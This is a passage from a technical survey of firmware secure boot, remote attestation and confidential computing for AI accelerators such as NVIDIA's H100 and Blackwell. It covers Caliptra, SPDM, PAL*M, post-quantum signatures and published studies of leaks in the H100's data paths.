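The security version is separate from the ordinary release number. Suppose releases 2.0 and 2.1 both have security version 6, and the vendor then releases 2.2, which fixes a serious flaw and has security version 7. While the chip's minimum is 6, all three releases will start. Once someone raises the minimum to 7, only release 2.2 will. Waiting to raise the minimum lets an operator test 2.2 and go back if it fails, but it also lets an attacker go back to a release with the flaw. A customer therefore needs to know the chip's minimum as well as the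 security version of the running firmware, and Caliptra puts both numbers in its certificates.

SP 800-193 requires an update mechanism to be able to block unauthorised rollback to a version with a known weakness. CHIPS Alliance asks for rollback counters that reach at least 64 and expects vendors to raise them sparingly. A chip maker can permanently turn off Caliptra's rollback protection, for instance because another chip on the board provides it.

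### Stolen keys and second signatures

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and leaked some of it, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. The certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware. A leaked firmware key could be harder to deal with, because Microsoft can block a certificate through a Windows update, but a chip with a single trusted key burned into its fuses can't be switched to a new one.

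Caliptra lets a vendor replace a stolen signing key. Its fuses hold one hash that covers a list of up to four vendor keys for ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Burning another fuse revokes a key, and the vendor then signs with the next one. This fuse has to be burned on each chip separately, and any chip where that hasn't happened would still accept the stolen key.

CHIPS Alliance requires *dual signing* for Caliptra's firmware, meaning that both the vendor and the chip's owner must sign it. A thief who has the vendor's key still needs the owner's. The owner can block a vendor release by not signing it, but can't install code that the vendor hasn't signed. This leaves open who should hold the second key, particularly when a cloud customer distrusts the machine's owner.

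The owner's signature blocks an attacker only if the owner has burned a hash of their public key into the chip's fuses. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image, so anyone with a vendor-signed image could add their own key and signature. Caliptra would start that firmware but include the unfamiliar key in its identity certificate, where a remote party could notice it.

Caliptra can also replace its running firmware without a restart. It repeats the signature checks during the update and does not start the new version if the owner's key, the selected vendor key or the first replaceable firmware has changed.

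### Mali GPUs and FAARM

Some processors don't check firmware signatures. Arm's Mali GPUs, found mainly in phones and other small devices, contain a microcontroller that schedules work and can access protected memory. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE, in which an intruder who controls the operating system substitutes malicious firmware that can copy protected data at over 40 megabytes per second or alter an AI model's results.

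FAARM, Hasan's proposed defence, moves the decision to load firmware from the driver to the *secure monitor*, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The vendor supplies the firmware with a signature and a file giving its version. The secure monitor hashes the firmware, checks the signature and compares the version with a stored counter. If the checks pass, it writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against changes. Because the secure monitor writes the firmware and locks the memory itself, the driver can't swap the firmware after the check.

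In Hasan's tests, the check took an average of 1.34 milliseconds and the lock 0.22, for a total of 1.56. FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 to load an old version. Hasan ran these tests in a software emulation on Google Colab, a cloud programming service, with a text file in place of the hardware counter. The tests show that the logic can reject tampered and old firmware, but the timings may not hold on a phone chip.

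The published procedure also has a mistake in its version check. It accepts firmware only if the version is higher than the last accepted one, then stores that version as the last accepted. The device would therefore reject the same firmware the next time it starts. The check needs to accept an equal version too, as Caliptra's does.

### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

A chip's read-only boot code contains the routine that checks the first signature. The chip's designers choose the signature algorithm before manufacture, and nobody can replace the routine later. If someone learns to forge that kind of signature, every chip with the routine will accept forged firmware for the rest of its working life. A firmware update cannot fix this, because the attacker can overwrite it with forged firmware.

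A large enough quantum computer could forge RSA and ECDSA signatures. The H100 uses RSA to check the GSP's loader. If that check runs in the FSP's replaceable firmware, NVIDIA could change the algorithm with an update, but it couldn't change the check in the FSP's read-only code.

In August 2024, NIST released its first three final standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers (NIST, 2024). They include ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Caliptra combines ECDSA with either ML-DSA or an older scheme, LMS, so an attacker has to forge both signatures.

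LMS relies only on a hash function. In Caliptra's version, the signer reduces the firmware to a 192-bit hash, treated as 48 digits from 0 to 15. For each digit, the signer has a secret random value and publishes, in condensed form, the result of hashing it 15 times. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes. The chip hashes it nine more times and compares the result with the published one. An attacker could turn the 6 into a 7 by hashing once more, so the signer also signs a three-digit checksum that falls whenever a digit of the message rises. To lower a checksum digit, the attacker would have to reverse the hash.

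Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature. LMS therefore joins many sets in a tree of hashes, and the hash at the top serves as the public key. Caliptra's trees have 15 levels, enough for 2¹⁵ (32,768) signatures each, and a vendor can have 32 trees. That is plenty for firmware releases, but the vendor must keep a reliable record of which sets it has used, because using one twice could let an attacker forge a signature.

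ML-DSA needs no such record. In simplified form, the secret key is two vectors with small entries, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the public key is a matrix *A* and the vector *t* = *As*₁ + *s*₂. If *t* were just *As*₁, ordinary algebra would reveal *s*₁. Adding the small unknown errors in *s*₂ makes recovering *s*₁ a hard problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

To sign, the vendor picks a random short vector *y*, rounds *Ay*, and hashes the result with the message to get a value *c*. The signature is *c* and *z* = *y* + *cs*₁. To verify the signature, the chip computes *Az* − *ct*, which equals *Ay* − *cs*₂. Because *cs*₂ is small, this rounds to the same value as *Ay*, and hashing that value with the message gives *c* again. The vendor retries with a new *y* if subtracting *cs*₂ would change the rounded value or if *z* would leak information about the secret.

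| Scheme in Caliptra | Public key | Signature | What a forger must solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | An elliptic-curve problem |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Reversing a hash function |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | A problem on structured lattices |

The choice between LMS and ML-DSA is also hard to reverse. At manufacture, the chip maker burns one hash into the chip, covering both the ECDSA key list and the LMS or ML-DSA key list. A chip set up for LMS would therefore reject firmware signed with ML-DSA, and vice versa.

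### The lattice results of November 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic published results it had found with unreleased Claude models on the lattice problems behind NIST's standards.

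The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For example, on a problem of size *n*, an exponential-time algorithm might take 2ⁿ steps and a quasi-polynomial one *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. At *n* = 1,024, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ steps versus 2¹⁰⁰. Doubling *n* raises the first to 2²⁰⁴⁸ but the second only to 2¹²¹, so larger keys add much less security than designers had expected.

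The real algorithm needs so much computation that this advantage doesn't appear at the key sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security.

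The panel expects the attack to improve, though it isn't clear whether improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. It advised against delaying the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. The US National Security Agency and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI also urged a quick move, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

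CIRG recommended that adopters of NIST's standards use the highest security level their application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly. Caliptra already uses ML-DSA at its highest level and combines it with ECDSA, but an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signature, leaving only ML-DSA as protection. Pairing ML-DSA with LMS would protect against a failure of either, but Caliptra's firmware format doesn't support that pair.

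A vendor can't quickly replace a signature-checking routine in read-only code. LMS looks like the safer choice for that first check, because the lattice results don't affect it and firmware vendors sign rarely enough to keep track of which one-time keys they have used. ML-DSA is easier to justify in later checks, where the vendor can still replace the code.

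## Measured boot and remote attestation

*Measured boot* hashes each piece of start-up code, records the hash and then lets the code run, so that someone can check the record later. Unlike secure boot, which blocks code with an invalid signature, it does not block any code.

Measurements are useful even on a machine with secure boot, because they can record which firmware version is running and, on an H100, whether confidential computing is on. A valid signature doesn't reveal either. In *remote attestation*, the device signs its measurements and sends them to a remote party, who decides whether to trust the machine with data.

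Many devices combine their measurements into one running value. The value starts as all zeros, and for each new item *D* the device computes

Rₙ₊₁ = H(Rₙ ‖ Dₙ₊₁)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each stage measures the next before starting it, so a tampered bootloader's hash is already in the record when the bootloader begins to run. The bootloader can add entries, but to remove its own it would have to reverse the hash.

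### The parties and the random number

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has published a common vocabulary for attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The table applies this vocabulary to a rented H100.

| Role | Task | Who does it for an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Measures itself and signs the result | The GPU |
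| Endorser | Vouches for the device's signing key | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that good firmware should produce | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Compares the report with the reference values | NVIDIA's cloud service or the customer's own software |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the outcome | The customer |

A signature doesn't show when the device made it. A dishonest operator could save a report from a clean machine, install tampered firmware, and send the saved report to every customer who asks. The verifier therefore sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, and the device includes it in the data it signs. A report saved earlier won't contain that number, so the verifier can reject it.

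A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many protected environments have no clock they can trust. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. A device may sign a hash today that it computed at start-up weeks ago.

### SPDM

The messages usually follow the Security Protocol and Data Model, or SPDM, from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) describes an exchange between a requester, such as a driver, and a device:

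1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, capabilities and cryptographic algorithms.
2. The requester fetches the device's certificates.
3. The requester sends a challenge, and the device signs it to prove that it holds the matching private key.
4. The requester asks for measurements and sends a 32-byte nonce. The device replies and signs the exchange, including the messages from step 1, so an attacker on the wire can't quietly steer the two sides towards weaker algorithms.
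5. If they need a protected channel, the two sides agree on keys and encrypt what follows.

Besides firmware hashes, a device can report its settings, its firmware's security version and its debug state. The debug field can show whether invasive debugging is active now, has been active since the last reset, or has ever been active since the device left manufacturing mode.

However, the specification makes certificates, challenges and measurements optional, although a device must support the negotiation in step 1. DMTF also lets vendors decide what most of the numbered measurement slots contain. A buyer therefore can't tell from "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet what the device measures, and needs the vendor's list of measurements. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* provides this list for a network card and identifies the firmware or configuration behind each hash.

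In March 2026 DMTF announced that ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM 1.3.1 as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. Support for post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA was added only in version 1.4, so a buyer who asks only for the ISO standard may not get it. Older versions also remain in use. Documentation from NVIDIA (2025) for its network devices specifies SPDM 1.1 with elliptic-curve signatures.

### Checking an H100

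An H100 in confidential-computing mode works with a *confidential virtual machine* on the server's processor, such as one protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The customer's software runs in this virtual machine, and the verifier can run there too. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the verifier's check by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools.

The verifier begins with a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual chips), the individual GPU and its attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver the other three. The verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching chain.

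Next, the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance after a key theft. These queries, too, can include a nonce, so that an attacker can't replay an answer from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field that shows whether the nonce in the reply matches.

The verifier then requests the attestation report and checks its signature. The GPU derives the signing key in much the same way as DICE does. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the video BIOS.

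The verifier uses those version identifiers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the video BIOS. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks. Finally, it compares the records in the report with the allowed values, and any mismatch means failure. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

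Because the check looks up reference files by version, an old release with a known flaw can still match its own reference file. The check will catch it only if NVIDIA has revoked that file's certificate or the customer's policy requires a newer version.

Outsiders also have trouble working out what some of the hashes cover. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum describes the whole procedure, from nonce to comparison, but still has to ask what the driver measurements cover. Software can compare two hashes without this information, but an auditor needs it to judge how much assurance a match provides.

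### Releasing a key to a rented server

Suppose an AI lab rents a server with an H100 to run its model. The lab encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key, so the server's operator can copy the file but can't read it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a manufacturer protects a model from its own customers, as a standard use of attestation.

The release could work as follows:

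1. The lab's key server sends a nonce to the confidential virtual machine on the rented server.
2. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair. It asks the server's processor for a signed report that contains the nonce, a hash of the temporary public key and a hash of the virtual machine's software.
3. The virtual machine gets a report with the same nonce from the GPU. It sends both reports and the temporary public key to the lab.
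4. The lab verifies both reports and checks them against its policy. For example, confidential computing must be on, debugging must be off, and the firmware must be a release the lab accepts.
5. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine recovers the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

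The temporary key keeps the operator from obtaining the key to the weights. Without it, the operator could present a genuine report from a good machine and have the lab send the weights' key somewhere else. Anyone who intercepts the lab's reply cannot decrypt it, because only the attested virtual machine has the private half of the temporary key.

The table shows three attempts, with nonces and hashes shortened to a few characters. The lab requires the hash a41 for the virtual machine and 9c2 for the GPU firmware. In the first attempt, the operator has installed old GPU firmware with a known flaw. In the second, the operator sends reports saved on an earlier day, when the right firmware was running. Before the third, the operator installs the right firmware and lets the machine respond normally.

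| | Old firmware | Saved reports | Right firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce from the lab | 4821 | 5566 | 7130 |
| Nonce in the reports | 4821 | 3907 | 7130 |
| Virtual machine hash | a41 | a41 | a41 |
| GPU firmware hash | 6e0 | 9c2 | 9c2 |
| Does the lab send the key? | No | No | Yes |

Software can already automate this. Trustee, for example, releases secrets according to the owner's policy after attestation. In the setup NVIDIA documents, it sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud verifier by default.

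The two reports come from different makers' chips, so someone has to establish that they describe the same machine. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a format for a combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is meant for customers who, before releasing a key, want proof that the processor, virtual machine and GPU belong together.

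### Which attackers the check stops

If another tenant had left altered firmware on the GPU, a hash would change and the lab would withhold the key. An implant in the BMC could go unnoticed, because neither report in the example covers the BMC's firmware. The lab would then depend on the virtual machine's isolation to keep the implant away from the weights.

A remote intruder with administrator rights on the host can't get the key by altering the virtual machine's software or the GPU's firmware before the attestation check. The intruder can still shut the service down, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability.

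This scheme mainly addresses attacks by a dishonest operator. It blocks the obvious ones, as the table shows, but fails if the operator can forge the processor's report, as is possible on AMD's Milan servers.

A supply-chain or physical attacker who sells a counterfeit GPU has no NVIDIA certificate for it. One who swaps a flash chip to load altered firmware has to get past secure boot and the hash comparison. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a genuine chip can pass both the certificate check and the hash comparison.

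*The vendor* can sign malicious firmware and publish its hash as a reference value. The report will match.

An attacker may also wait until the lab has released the key, then exploit a bug in the approved software. For example, the serving software, which answers users' requests, may have a flaw that lets a specially written request run the attacker's code. That code runs inside the virtual machine, where the weights are already decrypted. If the lab asks for another report, the hashes will still match, because the virtual machine started from the approved software. Gu and colleagues warn that whoever controls the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, since the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU.

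### From a valid report to a trustworthy device

It is tempting to argue that the report verifies, so the device is trustworthy. The argument needs four premises:

1. Only the device has the signing key.
2. The reference values describe good code.
3. The report comes from the machine that will receive the data.
4. Nothing important has changed since the measurement.

The secrecy of the key depends on the factory as well as the chip. If the manufacturer generates keys elsewhere and copies them into devices, it has to protect every copy, including in transit. If each device generates its own key, the factory has to ensure that nobody substitutes a different public key for certification, which is the gap in Caliptra 1.0. A key can also leak years later, as on Milan. Revocation then helps only if the vendor learns of the theft and acts on it.

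A match with the reference values shows only that the device loaded code the vendor approved. For example, a hash comparison would not have revealed the H100's unprotected command pointers. Somebody has to examine the code to know whether it is good, and outsiders don't have the source code for most of the H100's firmware.

An operator with one clean server and one tampered server might forward the lab's nonce to the clean one and return its answer. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the clean server's report is fresh. In the example, the temporary key ties the processor's report to one virtual machine. The GPU must also be tied to that virtual machine, and SPDM can do this. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for later traffic. A GPU that took no part in that exchange can't read the traffic. These measures don't prove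 where the machine is located.

The assumption that a device hasn't changed gets weaker as time passes after a measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's state can change immediately after it produces a report, so a verifier can only shorten the time in which a change goes undetected. Frequent attestation does that, and SPDM lets a device flag measurements that changed during an exchange. These methods can reveal a restart with different firmware, but not an attacker who hijacks running code that the device never measures again.

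The four premises aren't equally secure. Careful design can do a lot to secure the key and the link to the right machine. The other two premises are harder for a customer to establish, because attestation doesn't assess the quality of the code or monitor it as it runs. Even if all four hold, the customer has learned only that good code was running on a particular machine, which is useful but less than "trustworthy" suggests.

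### The vendor's several roles

NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues its certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. It also offers a cloud verifier, NRAS, which compares the GPU's measurements with those values. NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents NRAS as a way for customers to avoid running their own attestation infrastructure, and NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends it in the title. That recommendation may be fair if the concern is that a customer will set up a verifier badly. But NRAS does not protect against NVIDIA itself, or against a government or thief who can make NVIDIA's systems sign something.

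A customer can run the comparison locally instead. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification*, the local verifier takes a store of reference values and a revocation client as inputs. This removes NVIDIA's cloud service from the decision, but the reference values and the certificates needed to trust the GPU's signature still come from NVIDIA.

The general architecture doesn't require one company to fill all these roles. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft format for reference values, lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers. An owner could record the firmware hashes of a newly delivered GPU and check for later changes. This would catch an intruder who alters the firmware after delivery, but it would miss a back door in the original firmware, because the owner would have recorded that firmware's hash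 as the reference. An independent reference value is more useful when its supplier has read the source code and compiled it into a file identical to the delivered firmware.

An owner can also have the verifier accept only devices whose public keys are on a list, rather than every device the manufacturer vouches for. A key stolen from an H100 that isn't on the list would then fail verification. The owner still has to trust the vendor's design and factory.

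### PAL\*M and the attestation of models

Firmware attestation does not show which model a machine runs or what data that model was trained on. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extends attestation to questions like these. The system runs inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, together with an H100 GPU.

When a company reports a benchmark score for its model, PAL\*M lets a regulator check that the score came from the model with a given hash, without receiving the model. PAL\*M loads the model and the test questions, hashes them, runs the test and hashes the score. The processor then signs these hashes together with the name of the operation, a challenge to guard against replay, and the measurement of the virtual machine. The evidence also includes the GPU's own attestation. PAL\*M can produce similar evidence for training, fine-tuning, dataset changes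 and individual answers. Evidence about fine-tuning can be linked to evidence about an answer because both contain the hash of the same model.

Large datasets may not fit in protected memory, so the virtual machine reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them. The operator can alter that disk at any time, so hashing the dataset beforehand would miss later changes. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it. However, training usually takes records in random order, and a normal running hash would give a different result for each order.

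Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a *multiset hash*, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. For example, with a prime of 11 and three records that hash to 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If the operator replaces the last record with one that hashes to 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position to it before hashing, so the operator can't swap records on the disk unnoticed.

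Chantasantitam and colleagues measured PAL\*M's overhead relative to running the same work in a confidential virtual machine without it. The percentages below are calculated from their running times.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
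| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, data on disk | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Computing dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 13% |

The paper's headline figure is an overhead of under 11% for common operations, although a few of its own results are slightly higher. It measures overhead as a share of the total running time, including the added time, so the 66% overhead for a single answer means that the running time triples. Most of the delay comes from hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds, but a session spreads that time over many prompts. Producing the signed evidence takes only about a second.

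The team also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to verify that an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence. The proof treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit and doesn't model an operator who reassigns the GPU. The threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, and the team left training across many machines for future work. The experiments used one GPU and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they give only a rough idea of the overhead for a frontier model.

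PAL\*M lets a customer detect a swapped model file or altered training data, which firmware attestation alone would miss. It still relies on the processor and GPU makers for the underlying signatures, and a dataset's hash identifies the data but does not show that the data is good. If an attacker flips a bit of the model in GPU memory after PAL\*M has hashed the weights, the signed evidence will still contain the original model's hash.

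## Isolating a workload while it runs

Secure boot and attestation check an accelerator's firmware before a customer sends any data, but they don't protect the weights in memory from the server's operator. *Confidential computing* uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide a workload from the operator while it runs. The definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also requires attestation, so that a customer can check the isolated environment before relying on it.

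*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) distinguishes data in use from data at rest and data in transit. Encryption protects a file at rest on a disk and in transit over a network, but a program has to decrypt the file before using it, and anyone with enough privilege on the machine can then read the contents from memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during use.

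It also goes further than the usual separation between customers. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, gives each customer's virtual machine its own memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) similarly divides one GPU among several customers. These measures stop customers from reading each other's data, but the operator controls the hypervisor and can read every customer's data.

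Ordinary separation between tenants can leak too. *PAGE404* (2026) examined MIG on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a Hopper GPU. It found that supposedly isolated instances share hardware involved in moving memory pages, and it used that hardware to get information from one instance to another. The paper's reviewers valued the analysis but wanted a stronger attack, such as one that recovers a language model's input or output.

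### Why the chip needs readable weights

An accelerator can't do useful arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the ordinary way. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 4, so the correct product is 12. If encryption turns the 3 into 58, the accelerator calculates 232, and decrypting 232 doesn't give 12. *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculation on encrypted data, but large models run nowhere near normal speed with it.

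The weights therefore have to be unencrypted at least in the circuits that do the arithmetic. A chip can keep its memory encrypted and decrypt each number on the way to those circuits, as server processors do for confidential virtual machines. The H100 instead keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory and blocks the host (the server's operating system and hypervisor) from reading them.

### The protected region and the firewall

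Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects the confidential virtual machine that works with the H100, encrypting its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The GPU hardware sets aside most of its memory as a *compute protected region*. A program running in this region can't access memory outside it, so it can't copy the weights somewhere the host could read them.

Normally, an administrator on the host can use PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU, to read and change the GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings and status. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host's access to the protected region and hides most of the registers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its debugging port and limits the management controller (BMC) to basic information about the card's health. An intruder in the BMC would still control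 much of the server but have no direct route to the model in GPU memory.

The PCIe link itself is outside the protected area, and anyone with a bus analyser can record its traffic. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore encrypt what they send each other. The weights travel like this:

1. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU use the secret they agreed through SPDM to derive separate keys for different channels and directions.
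2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a portion of the weights and places it in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
3. A *copy engine*, a GPU circuit that moves data, fetches the encrypted portion, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The GPU runs the model. Results return the same way, and the copy engine encrypts them before they leave the region.

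Gu and colleagues listed all 44 keys that an H100 derives. Six protect communication with the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, and six protect communication with the Secure Processor (SEC2). The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which each have four keys because they use separate ones for each direction and for ordinary programs and the driver. Stealing one key therefore wouldn't expose all the traffic.

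The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines each key with a counter and attaches an authentication tag, a short code that the receiver recalculates. The counter prevents replays. If an attacker records message 7 and resends it when message 12 is due, the GPU recalculates the tag using 12, the tags don't match, and the GPU rejects the message. When the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, the hardware deletes the keys. SEC2 can also trigger a reset that wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

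### The IBM and Ohio State register scan

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how much of this protection they could confirm from outside the GPU. They used a server with AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They assumed that an attacker controls the host and can intercept PCIe traffic, reinstall the GPU's firmware, and move the GPU to another virtual machine.

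They first tested the firewall with a program that acts as a hostile administrator would. It tried to read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space with confidential mode off and then on, making 4,194,304 four-byte reads per scan.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

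The number of readable non-zero fields fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA has said that a limited set of registers stays accessible for managing the GPU, but it hasn't published what most of them do. The 1,042 fields may be harmless, but Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what they contain and why the host needs them.

The scan is good evidence that the firewall hides the contents of nearly all the registers. It is weaker evidence about what an attacker can change, because the program never tried to write to the registers. A zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean a hidden register, an unused address or a register that contains zero.

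### The six data paths

The researchers then examined how data crosses between the virtual machine and the GPU. They again monitored NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and they inspected the staging buffers from the host. For CUDA, NVIDIA's largely closed software for running programs on its GPUs, they substituted a modified encryption library that recorded each use. They found six paths:

| Path | What it carries | What the study found |
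|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Encrypted contents, but readable headers and changeable queue pointers |
| Transfers through the GSP | Reads and writes of protected memory | Encrypted data, but timing that can reveal its size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory access | Encrypted reports, but a visible pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Memory pages moving between processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted, but with an unprotected set-up queue |
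| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and the programs that process them | Protection unknown, because the software is closed |

An attacker can find the readable command headers quite easily because the driver keeps a table of their addresses in unprotected memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can go through memory one 4,096-byte page at a time and stop when the first number on a page equals that page's address. The commands' contents stay encrypted, but one header field gives the command's length in blocks. When a command was longer than one block, Gu and colleagues could infer its type with high accuracy.

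Timing leaks less information, but an observer might still use it to distinguish large transfers from small ones. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was fixed overhead, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Making every request take the same time, or adding random delays, would hide the difference.

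In unified virtual memory, SEC2 sets up the encrypted channels that later carry the work. The queue for these set-up commands is in unprotected memory, so an attacker could try to redirect it to malicious commands. But SEC2 checks a cryptographic code on each command, so it should reject any that the driver didn't create.

SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so its completion signals, including those for memory scrubbing, are exposed. An attacker who forged one might cause the driver to treat GPU memory as erased when it wasn't. Commands are harder to alter because SEC2 also checks them.

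These findings show that the operator can observe some of the GPU's activity and might interfere with the order of its work, but none of them gives the operator the model's weights or a user's prompts. The larger uncertainty is about the CUDA path, which carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request the expected encryption keys, which fits NVIDIA's description, but they couldn't trace how it protects each kind of data.

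Their paper includes no response from NVIDIA to the findings. It does record one improvement in a later driver, which gives memory scrubbing its own keys instead of reusing a key from another channel. One of the new keys is for encryption but was still unused, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the scrubbing commands later.

### Encrypted links on Blackwell

A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which have to exchange data. For its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, so an attacker who can tap those links or their switches could read or alter the data. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink traffic.

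Encryption also lets customers share a server's NVLink switches. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs. Each could see only its own GPUs, and both reported that confidential mode was on.

The operator still runs Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches. A customer can attest the virtual machine and the GPUs but can't check which version of Fabric Manager set up the group or where the switches will route its traffic. Link encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the customer has to trust the operator's configuration. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the routing settings.

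Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) say it does, although the second study measured speed and didn't test security. Yin and Wang say a firewall protects the memory without encryption, but for this they cite Gu and colleagues, who tested an H100. Yin and Wang's own measurements show little slowdown in GPU memory, which fits a firewall but could also fit fast encryption circuits. NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys for "GPU memories" without explaining what they encrypt. Encryption would matter most against an attacker who opens the chip package to reach the memory inside, and NVIDIA excludes attacks that sophisticated from its guarantee.

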